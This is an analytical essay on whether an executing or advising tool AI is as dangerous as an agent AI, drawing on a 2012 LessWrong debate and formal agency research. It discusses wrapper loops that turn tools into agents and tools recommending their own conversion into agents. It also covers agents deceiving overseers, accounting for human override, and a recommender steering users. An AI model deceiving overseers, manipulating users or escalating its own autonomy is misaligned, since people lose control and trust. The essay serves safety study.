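# Is a tool AI that can modify itself at a human's direction as dangerous as an agent AI?

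## The claim and the exchange it comes from

A tool AI works only on goals its user gives it. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without asking permission for each one. The usual argument for tool AI is that a human decides what it is used for. In 2012, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued that a tool AI is no safer than the human who uses it. The commenter reasoned that a tool AI lacks only an agent AI's ability to choose goals, so it could do anything for its user that an agent AI could do for itself. On this view, if an agent AI could rewrite itself without limit, a tool AI could also do so at a user's request.

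### Karnofsky's distinction

The argument began with Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The post explained why Karnofsky would not recommend the institute.

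In Karnofsky's summary, the Institute's view is that someone may soon build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The AGI would act to maximise its utility function, a single measure of how good an outcome is. Humans could not stop it, so the outcome would depend entirely on giving it a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably in harmony with what humans want.

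Karnofsky thought this plan extraordinarily dangerous even if the Institute did its work well. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even supposing that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the function was Friendly. His second objection, the relevant one here, was that the Institute had overlooked the alternative of building something other than an agent.

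His example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore the suggestion. The program plans routes far better than its user, but it does not drive the car, and it gains nothing if the user accepts its suggestion.

Karnofsky then expressed the distinction as two sets of instructions with the same first step but different second steps. The first step is to work out which action A would score highest on some parameter P, given a data set D.

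- A tool shows the user action A, along with the effects it would probably have on the way and the other actions that score well on P.
- An agent carries out action A.

If programmers can isolate the step in which software scores possible actions, they can choose whether it then executes the best one or reports the results. IBM's question-answering system Watson ran as an agent when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but the same system could list its top candidate answers with their scores. Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software could run as a tool in this way. He also thought, though not with high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering and scoring actions before executing any of them. If so, a programmer could leave the execution step out of an AGI as well.

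He had several reasons for calling an AGI in tool mode "far more safe" than one in agent mode, and the main one concerned deception. An agent trying to raise P has a motive to mislead anyone who stands in the way. A tool is instructed only to calculate what would raise P and display the result. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick its user, and he thought that describing it as "wanting" anything was a category error.

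The other reasons concern what people can do between the first step and any action in the world. They can inspect the program's reasoning and predictions, and they can run experiments, including tests of any utility function they might later want to give an agent. This mattered to Karnofsky because his first objection was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and switching on an all-powerful agent gives nobody a second try. He applied the same rule to gathering information. A tool takes its data set as fixed, and if more data would help, it reports what it would collect and why. Once such proposals had proved reliable, people could drop some of the checks, one domain at a time.

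In his summary, he still calls tools dangerous, though much safer than agents. He had earlier raised the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. The Institute answered more fully in June, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012).

### The thread

Well before that, a commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* picked out the tool-agent distinction as the main theoretical issue. The commenter took the Institute to be asserting a variant of Arthur C. Clarke's line about technology and magic, that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. The commenter wanted somebody to state that as a theorem, prove it, and show the proof to mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The comment argued that a proof might give new insight into the risk, and that if nobody could find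 one, that would support Karnofsky's low opinion of the Institute's competence.

Someone disowned the slogan in a short reply, and the person who had proposed the theorem later noted that Yudkowsky, the Institute's leading thinker on the subject, did not believe it. But the proposal shaped the discussion that followed. In the branch that opens with the question *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, the same commenter said that either tools are mathematically equivalent to agents, and so provably as dangerous, or Karnofsky's objection stands. The commenter claimed no opinion on which was right.

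Another participant then made the first half of the claim, writing that if "tool mode" means what it seems to mean, an AGI in tool mode is no safer than the person using it. Tool mode is therefore safer than agent mode if and only if the AGI acting as an agent would be less trustworthy than whoever ends up with the tool.

The advocate of proofs answered that this was another theorem, which somebody ought to prove and publish. If true, it would give an estimate of how dangerous a non-agent AGI could be. The advocate guessed that an AGI is potentially much more dangerous than a person, since people have had a lot of time to study people and none to study AGI. A third participant found the demand for a theorem baffling. To this participant, the claim that a tool is as safe as its user sounded like common sense about tools and human nature, though that did not make it true. The participant also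 doubted that anyone could feasibly express the claim mathematically.

The next objection, on the substance, was that a person with a dangerous tool still has limited speed of thought, a limited lifespan and no capacity for unlimited self-modification. The example was a crazy dictator whose super-capable tool AI tells him the best strategy for taking over the world. Somebody can still assassinate him, and however clever the plan is, it cannot unfold faster than his victims can notice and react. Another reader doubted that these limits would hold for long. The dictator's tool would presumably help him foil assassins too, and he would need fewer human advisers and managers who might turn against him. A medical expert system backed by a paranoid ruler's resources could also lengthen his life.

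The person who had made the "no safer" claim rejected this picture of a tool. They argued that a can opener opens cans at its owner's direction, rather than giving directions for opening them. Likewise, a super-capable tool AI would take over the world if a crazy dictator told it to. Presumably it would also extend the dictator's life and improve her mind on request, as far as it could. They then stated the general principle that only the choice of goals separates a tool AI from an agent AI, and applied it to self-modification.

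The commenter qualified the claim in two ways. The commenter thought unlimited self-improvement relatively unlikely for both tools and agents, and claimed only that whatever holds for one holds for the other. The commenter also agreed that a crazy dictator with a world-conquering tool is safer than an agent capable of conquering the world, if only because somebody might take the tool from her and use it for something else, since she might not think to order the tool to prevent that.

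### The argument in premises

The reasoning is spread over several comments, and the conclusion about safety came before the premise about capabilities. Put in logical order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A tool AI has every capability of the corresponding agent AI except that of choosing which goals to implement.
2. An agent AI could modify itself without limit to serve its own goals. (The commenter grants this for the sake of argument.)
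3. So the corresponding tool AI could modify itself without limit to serve its user's goals. (From 1 and 2.)
4. So it is unsafe to assume that a tool AI could not augment its user at the user's direction. (From 3.)
5. A tool AI does what its user directs, whatever that is.
6. So an AGI in tool mode is no safer than the person using it. (From 5, with 4 to meet the objection that a person has limits.)
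7. So an AGI in tool mode is safer than the same AGI in agent mode only if the agent mode is less trustworthy than that person. (From 6.)

Line 3 is about a machine that alters itself, but line 4 is about a machine that alters a human being. To connect them, the argument needs an unstated premise that an AI able to improve itself without limit could also improve a person, or at least make up for that person's slowness and short life. In line 6, "no safer than the person" is plausible only if it means no safer than that person would be with the AI's abilities at her command, since an ordinary person is not much of a threat to the world.

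Line 7 is a conditional, so it does not state that tools and agents are equally dangerous. The commenter weakened it during the thread from "if and only if" to "only if". To conclude that a tool AI is as dangerous as an agent AI, one has to add that the user is no more trustworthy than the agent would be. One also has to set aside the second qualification, because the chance of taking the tool away makes the world safer even though it doesn't make the dictator any nicer.

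Elsewhere under Karnofsky's post, a commenter made a similar argument by comparing a person who uses a tool to achieve a goal efficiently with an agent that achieves the same goal efficiently by itself. The commenter asked why anyone should prefer the first, since the important question is surely whether one endorses the goal. A reply offered two differences. The person probably already has a naturally evolved morality, so the designers don't have to solve the very hard problem of formalising one. And if almost everyone has access to the tool, the people who use it can hold each other in check. The first commenter accepted both points but thought evolved human morality so unreliable that it might be best if neither system ever became that powerful.

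### Two senses of "tool"

Karnofsky and the can-opener commenter meant different things by "tool." Karnofsky's tool stops after displaying a plan, while the commenter's carries out its user's orders. Another participant immediately replied that the comment used "tool" differently from the post, and that it was unclear whether a tool in this new sense differed from an agent at all.

The same confusion came up in a discussion of cars. A reader imagined telling a super-intelligent car to get to Albany as fast as possible, and the car sending emotionally manipulative emails to other drivers to keep them off the road. A reply in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* pointed out that a system in Karnofsky's tool mode presents a plan and takes no action, so the car must be running in agent mode. The car is a tool only in the everyday sense that it has an owner and does what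 the owner asks.

The term "tool AI" covers two kinds of system. An *advising tool*, such as Karnofsky's, computes and reports plans but doesn't carry them out. An *executing tool*, such as the can opener, the dictator's machine or the car, carries out its user's orders. Both are tool AIs because their goals come from the user. Karnofsky's arguments for safety rely on the pause between the plan and the act, so they are about advising tools, while the seven-step argument is about executing tools.

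An *oracle* is an AI confined to answering questions, and from the outside it can look just like a tool that gives advice. Karnofsky insisted that the two are different. The discussions of oracles he had seen described an agent in a box, with its own utility function and humans trying to contain it by force. Another version gave the oracle a carefully designed utility function that left it "wishing" to be helpful, which he thought was probably as hard to build as a Friendly AI. His tool had no utility function, so there was nothing to contain. The can-opener comment also denied that a tool is an oracle, but on the grounds that a tool does more than answer questions.

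*Self-modification* covers any change that an AI designs or makes to its own code, training or weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training). The definition includes both designing and making because the two kinds of tool would modify themselves differently. In a discussion of a repost, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), one reader took Karnofsky to mean that an advising tool could improve itself, though never automatically. On this reading, the tool might report how it would rewrite its program, and humans would then have to make the change. An executing tool would make the change itself if ordered to. The can-opener comment also uses "self-modification" and "self-improvement" interchangeably, though a system can change itself for the worse. The comment does not define "unlimited" for either term.

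These terms still overlap. An executing tool that takes a thousand steps on one order without checking back fits the definition of an agent AI, because it selects and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal without asking about each one. One commenter suggested a programmer's test, under which a tool halts and waits for human input somewhere in its cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting. By that test, Google's web crawler, which fetches pages for the search engine, is an agent. So is the dictator's machine, unless it stops to consult her along the way. If the machine still counts as a tool, it must be because its goal came from her.

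## What it means for an AI to choose its own goals

"Choosing goals" can mean at least four things, and any useful tool has to do two of them. The meaning matters because the can-opener commenter's premise was that the only difference between an agent AI and a tool AI is that the agent can choose its goals. Similarly, if the dictator's machine is a tool only because its goal came from her, then whether it is a tool depends on what it takes for a goal to come from someone.

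### Four senses of choosing a goal

A *final goal* is what a system is ultimately trying to bring about. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because that helps with the final goal. An AI might choose its goals in any of these senses:

- It has a final goal that nobody assigned.
- It forms instrumental goals in order to reach a final goal that somebody did assign.
- It settles what a vague instruction means.
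- It acquires a goal in training that no designer wrote down.

Suppose a user orders an executing tool to cure a disease. The order doesn't specify whether a pill that suppresses the symptoms for life would count, which side effects are tolerable, or whether a treatment that only billionaires can afford is any use. It doesn't even rule out ending the disease by killing the patient, which the user surely doesn't want. The tool has to settle these questions before it can rank its plans. It could ask the user about some of them, but then it has to decide which ones are worth asking about.

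A tool AI also needs instrumental goals. Curing a disease takes tissue samples, computing time, a laboratory, money and trial volunteers, none of which the user asked for. A tool that couldn't set such goals for itself could only follow a plan the user already had.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write that recent AI agents share the ability to split a given goal into subtasks and carry out each one without direct human intervention. Their example is a request for help with writing "a great ICML paper about AI agents" (ICML is a machine-learning conference). An ideal agent would begin by retrieving highly cited ICML papers. That step is an instrumental goal, but it also involves interpreting "great" as related to citations, which nobody told the agent to do.

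An advising tool also does both of these things, but only in the plans it writes. Its plan for curing the disease will list the laboratory and the volunteers, and its ranking of plans will reflect some view of what counts as a cure. The user can at least read the plan and object before anyone recruits a volunteer.

The premise is false if "choosing goals" includes forming instrumental goals or interpreting instructions, since tools do both. It is plausible only for final goals, because the user picked the disease and a tool with no other final goal has nothing else to work toward.

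Goals acquired in training are a problem for the premise because developers choose the data and the score that training improves, but not the goals that result. If training gives an executing tool a final goal of its own, the tool no longer fits the definition of a tool AI, whatever its makers call it. The premise therefore assumes that training has not done this, which somebody would have to establish for each system.

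### Agents get their goals from somewhere too

In the 2012 thread, the person who asked what separates a tool from an agent began with a similar definition, in which an agent has its own goals and a tool has goals that someone else set. But evolution set the goals of human beings, and programmers would set those of an artificial agent. The questioner therefore asked how, at the level of the machine, a tool that a user orders to pursue goal G differs from an agent that a programmer builds to pursue G. The questioner also wondered whether every agent might just be a tool, perhaps a badly made one, of the forces that created it.

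Computer scientists haven't agreed on what it means for an AI to choose its own goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven influential definitions of an AI agent. Only one, from 1997, describes an agent as pursuing "its own agenda". Another, from 1999, describes agents as acting to meet their "design objectives", which are set by their designers.

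The questioner's point is hard to dispute if we imagine two machines that run identical code and store the same goal, G, in the same place in memory. A programmer typed G into one at the factory, and a user typed it into the other this morning. If nothing else differs, the machines will behave identically for the rest of the day.

How long a goal lasts depends on what the goal is, so persistence does not reliably distinguish an agent from a tool. Many tools do stop when their task is over, but a user who tells a tool to "make sure this disease never comes back" has given it a task with no end. A programmer can also give an agent a goal that expires on a set date.

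Another reply is that an agent starts work unasked. Mitchell and colleagues quote Aristotle imagining instruments that do their own work "at the word of command or by intelligent anticipation", and anticipation does sound more like agency. But a machine following a standing order can also start work without a new request. A thermostat turns on the heating at four in the morning because its owner set the temperature last October. Initiative also plays no part in the distinction as one participant in the 2012 thread pictured it, with both kinds of AI waiting for instructions. The agent drives the user home when told "Take me to my house", while the tool displays the quickest route when asked for it.

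The best reply is that the user can change a tool's goal. This criterion concerns the machine's present state rather than its history, so it can distinguish two machines that received the same goal from different people. But calling a machine a tool doesn't establish that its goal can be changed. A programmer can leave an agent's goal open to editing, and a tool that carries out orders may be hard to redirect halfway through a large one. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) analyse a system whose actions a human can override, and conclude that it would generally do worse at its goal if it ignored how the overriding works. The system won't necessarily resist being overridden, but it will take possible interference into account, so builders who want its goal to stay changeable have to design for that.

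An executing tool ordered to pursue G and an agent programmed with G can therefore be the same program. This supports the commenter's premise, since identical programs have identical abilities. It also weakens the case that taking orders makes the program safer.

### What formal definitions of agency measure

Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have tried to define agency mathematically. The three definitions below all draw partly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to attribute goals to a thing when doing so helps predict its behaviour. None of the definitions includes a term for who chose the goal.

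Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". An *agent* description names a goal and supposes that the system pursues it more or less rationally. An observer who starts with no preference between the two, and then watches the system for a while, should put the probability that it is an agent at

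$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}$$

Here $M_d$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device descriptions under consideration, and $M_g$ is its probability averaged over all the goals.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds overwhelmingly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. In another run it headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one, and it still counted as an agent if the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal.

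The experimenter could dictate the triangle's moves, so any goal the triangle seemed to have was the experimenter's, but this made no difference to the result. An executing tool that occasionally gets a new order is like the triangle that switched balloons, so on this definition the tool is an agent with changing goals.

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. By that standard, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe looks perfectly designed for the job. They instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

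The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse standing on ice in the middle of three squares. It moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. There is cheese in the right square with probability 0.9, and in the left square the rest of the time. The experimenter lowers the 0.9 to 0.1 and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change. If the mouse then starts heading left, it is an agent.

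The same kind of experiment separates final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting its behaviour to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of reaching the cheese. One could in principle run this test on the tool that is curing a disease, by convincing it that a laboratory will no longer help with the cure. If it keeps trying to acquire the laboratory, it has a final goal that the user never gave it.

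On this definition, an executing tool that changes its plan when the facts change is an agent, whoever gave the order. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency", and adds that AI researchers' conditions for agency are generally much looser than the ones people apply to humans. The definition still excludes a thermostat on its own, which would carry on as before if its heater started cooling the room. It includes the thermostat together with its designers, because they would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues similarly hold that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), the training process is an agent, but the finished system, with its weights frozen, generally isn't.

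The source of a goal can still affect what a system has an incentive to influence. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender whose designers worry that it will nudge users toward extreme views, because those make clicks easier to predict. An earlier paper led by Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for real clicks. But if the designers built that model from past click data, users' responses to recommendations still shape the recommender's goal, and therefore its policy. Kenton and colleagues think it is fair to describe such a system as influencing its users in a goal-directed way. An assigned goal therefore isn't automatically safe, even when its content comes from the users.

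MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a quantity. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour and $U$ is a utility function representing a goal. Each $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for that decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The candidates $\pi'$ are policies that reach a given average score on $U$ and are otherwise as random as possible. MEG therefore measures how much better than chance we can predict the system's choices if we assume it pursues $U$ with some degree of skill. If the goal is getting cheese, a mouse that picks a direction at random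 scores 0. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues mention systems that take an instruction as part of their input, as an executing tool does. Measuring how goal-directed such a system is requires including the instruction in the description of its goal. For example, a mouse might receive an order on each run, half the time to get the cheese and half the time to avoid it, and always obey. Its MEG with respect to getting cheese is 0, since it gets the cheese only half the time. But its MEG with respect to following the order is 0.69, so it is exactly as goal-directed as the mouse that always goes for the cheese.

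MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem that shows why unassigned final goals are harder to detect. If a system's decisions can affect its target only through some intermediate thing, the system will appear at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate thing as toward the target. If every route to the cure runs through the laboratory, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the laboratory is a final goal for the tool or only a means to the cure. Finding out requires an intervention like the one Kenton and colleagues describe.

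Goals that nobody wrote down cause a similar difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for crossing a grid with a cliff along its top edge, and gradually enlarged the region that earned the reward. As the region grew, the written reward described the policies' behaviour less well, and a narrower goal that covered only the nearest rewarded squares described it better. This was harmless on the grid, and because the policies were optimal, it wasn't caused by a failure in training. But a goal can fit a system's behaviour in familiar conditions merely because it correlates with the true one, and MacDermott and colleagues leave how to tell such goals apart to future work. A tool that obeys in familiar conditions may therefore have a different goal that happens to produce the same actions there.

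### What an advising tool lacks

The premise fits advising tools much less well. Karnofsky's tool doesn't choose its final goal, but it also doesn't carry out its plans or gather its own data. It lacks initiative because it computes an answer only when a user asks for one. It also lacks persistence because, after answering, it doesn't check whether the plan worked or revise it unless the user asks another question.

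MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero goal-directedness toward anything it can't influence, but a tool that only advises does influence the world when people follow its advice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe such a system as working in a "mediated" environment, where it affects the outside world only through human intermediaries. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars.

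Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system's efficacy, its power to affect its surroundings, from 0 to 5. A system with wide control over its environment gets 5 if it acts physically and 4 if it works through people. For a system with a narrow range of effects, the corresponding grades are 3 and 2. Human mediation therefore lowers the grade by one step, and a very powerful adviser outranks a weak system that acts for itself. They offer the grades as rough guidance that needs refinement, so the one-step difference doesn't measure how much human mediation matters, though the ordering is sensible. Karnofsky was right that the gap between plan and act matters, but how much depends on how capable the adviser is and how readily people follow its advice.

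### Autonomy by degrees

In practice, software rarely falls neatly into either category. Mitchell and colleagues sort AI systems into five levels according to how much of the program the model controls:

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the program runs |
| Router | When functions run | How functions work |
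| Tool call | How functions run | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing further |

No level in this table includes choosing a final goal. Even at the top level, Mitchell and colleagues' sample code begins with a user's request. They argue that nobody should build systems of this kind, because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Yet such a system would count as an executing tool, as long as it worked only on what its user asked for.

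Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy and goal complexity on separate scales. The autonomy scale runs from a system that can act only as its principal (whoever directs it) dictates, through one that does most tasks alone but needs its principal for critical decisions, to one that operates without any oversight. The goal scale runs from no goal to "unbounded" complexity, and a system generates its own goal structures only at that last level. They place the interpretation of underspecified objectives at the same level, which seems too high given how much interpretation an order to cure a disease requires. But separating the two scales is useful, because a system could have complete autonomy in pursuing one simple goal that its owner assigned.

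In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes autonomy from generality and intelligence. He reserves the term AGI for systems that are high in all three, and uses "Tool AI" for powerful systems that are not, and that people can control to a degree that matches their capability. A narrow system could qualify as Tool AI even if it is quite autonomous within its field. The dictator's machine would not qualify, because conquering the world takes a great deal of all three properties, even when she gives the order. Aguirre's case for building tools therefore doesn't support the idea that an executing tool is safe.

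Others would call every AI system a tool. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. She argues that agency requires forethought, intentionality, and the ability to regulate and reflect on oneself, and that machines currently have none of these. In her view, people supply the goals and AI is a means of reaching them. She wants to keep people at the centre of how society thinks about AI, and she also warns against becoming too dependent on it.

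We can accept all of this about minds and still know little about how dangerous an AI is. A machine can carry out a dictator's orders without reflecting on itself. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that AI systems have genuine agency in the philosophical sense, but they still find that risk rises as users give up control.

The commenter's premise therefore holds for executing tools, if "choosing goals" means having a final goal that nobody assigned and if training hasn't already supplied one. It holds almost by definition, because an executing tool that works through a long order unsupervised is an agent whose goal came from its user. The premise is false for Karnofsky's advising tool, which also lacks initiative and persistence and can't carry out actions or gather its own data. However, a short program could supply much of what is missing by repeatedly querying the tool for the next action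 and carrying it out.

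## Whether an agent's abilities carry over to a tool

The claim that a tool could do for its user whatever an agent could do for itself has the form of a *reduction* in computer science. One problem reduces to another if any method that solves the second can, with a little extra work, also solve the first. For example, finding the largest number in a list reduces to sorting, because the largest number is the last entry once the list is sorted from smallest to largest.

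If a small addition turns a tool into an agent, then whoever has the tool almost has the agent. The can-opener commenter's argument requires that a tool can have all of an agent's abilities, which follows if a small subtraction turns an agent into a tool. When the tool executes orders, neither needs any change to become the other, since a tool ordered to pursue G and an agent programmed with G can be the same program. The comparison is harder for a tool that only advises, because it can't act.

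### From tool to agent

The emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), which GiveWell published, contain an early version of the advising tool that Karnofsky wrote out as code. With the names simplified, it looks like this:

```
goal = build_goal(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score is the highest so far, remember this action
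report(remembered action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes, and Karnofsky assumed only human-level skill at understanding what the user wants. The middle lines are the *planner*, which takes a goal and a situation and returns a plan. It works through a fixed list of actions, using a fixed data set larger than any person could take in. The last line displays the highest-scoring action much as Google Maps would, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which function worried him, and a week later Tallinn named the prediction function.

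In his 2012 post Karnofsky said that his tool had no utility function, but the 2011 code builds one for each request, under that name. It lasts only as long as the request and does nothing except rank options. Still, the code already contains everything an agent needs to pick an action. If we replace `report` with `execute`, the program acts once. To make it keep acting we put the planner inside a *wrapper loop*:

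```
goal = build_goal(user_request)
repeat:
    add the latest observations to data
    action = best action the planner can find
    execute(action)
```

Tallinn had described this loop five days before he saw the code, as a trivial "master" program that somebody might connect to the tool deliberately or through a bug. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the tool for which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Later he used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to act. He asked whether it wasn't rather trivial to turn Karnofsky's tool into a genie or a sovereign by adding a main loop.

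Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He was unsure because a program that can only send data packets won't necessarily accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. He thought the counterargument, that a superior intelligence would work out how to overpower humans just as humans worked out how to kill elephants, was also probably but not definitely correct.

The reduction needs the outputs to reach the world, then, and it also needs two other things that the emails discuss less directly.

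One is a planner that can cope with the results of its own actions. In Karnofsky's code, a person asks one question and gets one answer from fixed data. In a loop, each action changes the situation the planner faces next, so it can end up in situations its data never covered. The essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an example from the board game Go. Some strategies are so bad that no human plays them, so a program trained only on human games may respond to them very poorly. Such errors also compound. Suppose a planner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. On average, it will waste about 5 steps of a 100-step task but about 19 steps of a 200-step task, because a longer task has more steps at which it can go wrong and more steps to lose afterward.

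The other is a goal that somebody can write down. A user of Google Maps can reject a bad route, but nobody in the loop can reject a bad plan, so the scoring function has to be right about every outcome the planner might consider. The oxygen level is easy to measure, which is presumably why Tallinn chose it, while "cure this disease" leaves a great deal unspecified. A loop with a badly written goal can still be an effective agent, but it will be effective at something the user didn't want.

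Today's software agents suggest that these conditions often hold well enough for the agents to be useful. Most are a language model inside a loop of this kind, in which a program gives the model the task and the results so far, runs whatever the model proposes, and asks again. A program can also affect far more of the world by sending data than it could in 2011, including by paying people online to do physical work. I think Karnofsky's "probably" still holds, but his "not definitely" is harder to defend, at least for a planner as capable as the one he imagined.

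People can also be part of the loop. Gwern points out that many drivers follow the routes Google Maps suggests, which changes the traffic, and the program then receives data about the new traffic. People who follow a tool's advice without much thought and report back what happened are doing the job of `execute`.

The user doesn't have to think of the loop, either. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that for almost any goal, the best plan a capable tool could report is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because the tool is the most useful resource its user has. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that copies the tool's software into an agent as a side effect. A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop is passive, and that Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask for Tunbridge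 Wells. One reply was that a tool told to suggest a plan and then stop could still suggest turning it into an agent. The reply seems right to me, though how often such a plan would rank first depends on how the tool scores cost, delay and risk.

The wrapper adds persistence but doesn't make the planner better at planning. Tallinn suspected that Karnofsky's tool was safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. If so, the agent built from it would have the same weakness. Karnofsky didn't fully accept this description. He thought predicting individual humans precisely might be impossible at any level of intelligence, since we can't predict a particular insect very precisely even though we're much smarter than it is. That limit would apply to agents and tools alike.

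### From agent to tool

Gwern argues that agents are at least as capable as tools, and calls the proof trivial. An agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, which makes it a tool. It therefore does at least as well as a tool, and can do better when acting helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that it looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses.

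If $A$ is the set of things an agent could do and $T$ is the smaller set open to an advising tool, the argument is that the best option in $A$ must be at least as good as the best option in $T$:

$$\max_{\pi\in A}V(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in T}V(\pi)$$

Here $V$ is how well the system performs. This is correct, but the commenter needs the reverse, that for every agent there is a tool at least as capable. One way to build such a tool, suggested by Gwern's argument, is to disconnect the agent from anything it could act with, describe a situation to it, and read off the action it would have taken.

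The result is a fairly poor version of Karnofsky's tool. It recommends an action but gives none of the predictions that were supposed to let the user judge that action. It also gives only the first step, because the agent would choose its second step after seeing the effects of the first. To get a whole plan with its likely consequences, we need the agent's expectations about the world as well as its choices. Some agents have an explicit predictive model that we could copy, but others have only learned which action to take in each situation.

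### Recovering the agent's predictions

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct how its environment works. By their definition, a world model gives an estimate $\hat p$, for every state $s$, action $a$ and possible next state $s'$, of the true probability $p$ that the action leads from $s$ to $s'$. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term more loosely, for video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

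The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that never change. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

A goal in this setting is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "eventually reach this state and take this action there" or "be in that state on the next step". A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. The number $n$ is the goal's *depth*. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that its policy then determines a world model with

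$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose we want to extract from a robot how often a door that sometimes sticks will open when the robot pushes it, but we can't look inside the robot. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can nod, and then the door must open at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or it can wave, and then the door must open more than $k$ times. The first movement commits the robot to one alternative, so a competent robot will pick the likelier one. If it waves when $k$ is 10 and nods when $k$ is 90, we raise $k$ gradually to find where it switches. A switch near 70 means that the door opens about 70% of the time.

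One hundred pushes correspond to a depth of 201, so for a perfect robot the error in this case is at most about 0.05. The same bound holds for a robot with only a tenth of the best possible success rate if its goals are about ten times as deep. An agent that is competent over long sequences must therefore have accurate knowledge of its environment, even if it usually fails.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then tried to recover the world model from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered model fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption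 about competence. But the agents planned with explicit models, so the test doesn't show that an agent without a built-in model acquires one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides better evidence on that point. It studies agents trained without an explicit model to control a simulated two-jointed arm. Four goals were enough to extract a world model from an agent's Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow each action. Across networks of different sizes, the agents that earned more reward almost always contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This extraction is easier than the one in the theorem because Q-values contain more information than choices do.

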